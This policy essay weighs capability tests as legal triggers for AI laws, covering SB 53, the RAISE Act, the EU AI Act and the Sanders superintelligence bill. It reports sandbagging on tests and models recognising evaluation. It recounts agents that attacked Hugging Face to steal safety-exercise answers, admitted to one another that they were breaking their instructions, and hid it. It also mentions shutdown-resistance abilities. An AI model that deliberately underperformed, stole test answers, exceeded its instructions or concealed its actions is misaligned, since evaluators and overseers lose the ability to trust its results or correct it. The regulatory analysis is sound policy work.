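Hooker proposes combining several measures of performance into one index. This helps when one benchmark stops being informative, but an average can hide a dangerous ability. If a law used an index of five equally weighted tests with a threshold of 60, a model that scored 95 on planning laboratory work with viruses and 40 on the other four tests would average 51 and not be covered. A harmless model that scored 62 on every test would be covered. A law against misuse should cover a model that scores high on any one dangerous ability, whatever its average.

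She also suggests setting the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year. It would never go out of date, but a developer couldn't tell whether its model was above the threshold until its competitors had released theirs.

The best solution is for the statute to name the harm and the standard, and for an agency to choose the benchmarks and replace them when they stop being informative. The statute could say, for example, that a model must not substantially help a novice build a biological weapon. The European Union's AI Act partly follows this approach by requiring the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend the Act's thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. However, this approach gives an agency considerable power over who is covered, which the trade groups opposed when California considered it for SB 53.

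### Models and developers that underperform

Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". A developer can sandbag by choosing easy tests or by training its model to do badly on hard ones. A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge. California's working group reported in 2025 that models can often recognize when someone is testing them.

Test results can also be too high. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026 while looking for the answers to a safety exercise. They acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their instructions, and tried to hide it. A score obtained with stolen answers doesn't measure the skill the exercise was meant to test, although stealing them is strong evidence of hacking ability. A law that requires more tests of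 dangerous abilities should therefore also require secure places to run them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more basic objection that a capability trigger gives developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on the largest developers for most of what it knows about the dangers of their models.

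This is a nearly decisive objection to using capability as the only trigger. But a law can avoid the problem by requiring every developer above a compute or spending threshold to test for dangerous abilities. A developer could then no longer escape the law by not testing, because failing to test would itself be a violation.

It would still have a reason to test gently. Several rules could reduce that temptation:

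- Outside testers could fine-tune the model and give it tools, to bring out abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal.
- The law could treat an inconclusive result as a positive one, as Anthropic did voluntarily when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4.
- Employees who report rigged tests could have legal protection.

These rules cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, but the law often gives weight to imperfect tests. Drug regulators approve medicines after trials too small to reveal rare side effects, and then keep watching for problems. A capability test needs to be accurate enough for the duty it triggers, and a duty to publish a report requires much less accuracy than a duty to withdraw a product.

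### Who does the measuring

In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought that regulators might lack the expertise to check a developer's results, and that outside testing was not yet a mature industry. The situation has since improved. CSIS reports that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies joined voluntarily, so the agreements don't show what would happen if a bad result carried a legal penalty.

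State legislatures have hesitated to require outside evaluation. California lawmakers added a requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had one, which lawmakers dropped after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, and a Michigan bill includes one. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, but lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

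An audit doesn't necessarily test a model's capability, so a developer could comply fully with Illinois's law while its model became more dangerous. To use capability as a trigger, a state would need people who can examine the model itself. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, broadly supports the law but concludes that California will need to strengthen its ability to evaluate AI.

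The amount of testing depends on where the compute filter is set. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median projection of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 above 10^26. If a thorough test takes four specialists two months, testing every model once would take 110 person-years at the lower threshold and 54 at the higher one. The European Union or the federal government could handle either workload. New York's oversight office, which announced its first full-time employee in September, could not handle either soon without outside help.

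### How the European Union designates models

The EU's AI Act already uses capability as a legal trigger. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The EU AI Act uses compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

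The Commission can also designate a smaller model if it finds the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Heim and Koessler list the criteria it has to consider, including the model's number of parameters, training data, kinds of input and output, capabilities, and how many people and businesses use it.

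Like the European rules, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 had a clause covering capable smaller models and an exemption for harmless larger ones. The main difference is who decides whether a model is covered. California expected each developer to judge whether its future model would be equivalent to a model from 2024. In Europe, a developer whose training compute is below 10^25 operations can in practice rely on that figure until the Commission tells it otherwise, so a start-up doesn't have to forecast its model's scores to find out whether it has missed a deadline.

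SB 1047's clause also used a fixed standard of comparison, the level of 2024, while the EU's rises with the frontier. Under the EU's standard, a model that was dangerous in 2026 might no longer count as high-impact in 2029. But the EU's presumption that a model is high-impact stays at 10^25 operations until the Commission changes it. Many models above that figure are now well behind the leaders, so their developers have an obvious argument for an exception.

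Designation has the opposite timing problem from a forecast, because it usually comes after the model exists. For example, a regulator with the Commission's powers could have designated DeepSeek's R1 despite its low training compute, but only after thousands of people had downloaded the weights. Designation could still have required DeepSeek to assess the risks and report serious incidents, but nobody could have recalled the copies already downloaded.

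A regulator with this power may still fail to notice a dangerous model, or may hesitate to act against a company it wants to attract. Even so, designation under published criteria is fairer than the American practice that ARI describes, because a developer can see what the regulator considered and dispute it. No agency in California or New York has this power over frontier models.

### The superintelligence bill's precursor traits

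Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress on 23 September 2026. The bill relies on capability much more than any of the state laws do, and uses capability to define what is illegal. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives it little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill is still a useful example of a capability trigger with severe penalties.

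The bill uses three separate tests. The table combines descriptions from Stan (2026), *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, and Reason.

| What the bill covers | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Outperforms humans in most domains or tasks, or is able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban |
| A system with a "precursor" trait | Shows any one of six listed traits | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
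| Advanced AI | Trained with 10^25 or more operations | Immediate pause until a new federal department has staff and rules, then a charter for each company |

Human performance is a vague standard, and the sponsors seem to have changed it within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's outline of the bill, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version Stan describes requires a system to outperform humans at most tasks. This is considerably narrower, since a model could match people at translation, programming and examinations and still be worse at most other things. Neither description specifies which humans to use for the comparison, and a model might outperform the average adult at nearly everything but do worse than a specialist in every field.

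Judging by its sponsors' own description of today's models, the bill's list of precursor traits would outlaw AI systems that companies already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reports that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The list starts with the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it, and also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. When the sponsors announced the bill, they warned that today's models could already do both.

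This criticism is convincing. "Automate" has no minimum, and even simple software that tries different training settings automates a small part of AI research. "Greatly accelerate" implies a minimum but doesn't specify it. Even if everyone accepted METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, lawyers could still argue about whether doubling counts as "greatly".

The sponsors could reply that they mean to cover existing models. The bill's outline has the new department supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, which makes sense only if some systems already have those abilities. However, a developer needs to possess a model to repair it. A workable version would have to let developers lawfully keep such a model for a period while they removed the dangerous ability or showed that it wasn't there.

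Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" that bans only recursive self-improvement. This would drop five of the six traits but keep the hardest one to define. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, according to Reason. A ban would have to distinguish a researcher who asks a model to debug training code from a laboratory that lets a thousand agents design the next model unsupervised, since both are using AI to improve AI.

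For the pause, which would start at once, the sponsors used a compute threshold.

### Does a ban need a more certain trigger than a disclosure duty?

A ban needs a clearer trigger than a disclosure duty, but it doesn't always need stronger evidence that the model is dangerous. The second point follows from weighing the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *B* the harm that a rule prevents if it is, and *C* the cost of the rule if the model is harmless. The rule is worth having when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

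*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

Suppose that a disclosure duty costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if a model is dangerous. The duty is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. Now suppose that a ban would destroy a product worth $10 billion if the model is harmless, and prevent $100 billion of harm if it is dangerous. The ban is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 9%.

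That fits the common view that a harsher rule requires better evidence. But a harsher rule can be justified on weaker evidence if the harm it would prevent is large enough. If the ban would prevent a loss of $100 trillion, it is worthwhile at a probability of about 0.01%. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone will therefore accept a ban on much weaker evidence than people who are worried about a serious cyberattack. Much of the dispute over the precursor traits is about how large *B* is, and better testing will not settle that.

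People also need to know beforehand what is illegal, because the bill threatens individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague about what it prohibits. According to Reason, the penalties also apply to reckless violations. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so an engineer who had no idea that a model could speed up AI research would probably be safe, but one who had tested it and seen worrying results might not be.

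A ban with criminal penalties makes Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection much stronger. A developer that finds a dangerous ability has to write a report under a disclosure law, but under a ban the same finding could be evidence for the prosecution. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run the test.

A ban could avoid this by applying only after an agency has tested a model and listed it as prohibited, much as drug laws list controlled substances. But the listing might come too late for a model that could escape or be copied.

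Under a licensing system, a developer whose model exceeds a certain amount of compute may not release it, or may not continue training it, until tests have ruled out the prohibited abilities. The developer knows exactly when it has to stop, and capability determines whether it may go on. The charters in the Sanders bill could work this way, depending on the rules that the new department wrote. Developers of harmless models would also have to wait for clearance, and some might wait a long time because tests cannot prove that an ability is absent.

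Heim and Koessler suggest that, as a general rule, cruder measures should trigger lighter and less final duties. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as a developer can drop them if its model turns out to be harmless. A short pause might qualify, but a permanent ban based on compute would not.

A crude trigger does little damage in a law that only requires disclosure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that when developers only have to register or document their models, covering too many models mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. Restrictions on releasing a model need a more careful weighing of benefits and drawbacks. This is a good defense of SB 53 and the RAISE Act against the objection that they cover harmless large models, but not against the objection that they miss dangerous small ones.

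Capability could be most useful as a way to add models that the compute threshold misses. A state agency could designate a small model based on a few worrying test results, without waiting for proof. If the agency were wrong, the developer would have lost some staff time and published an unnecessary report.
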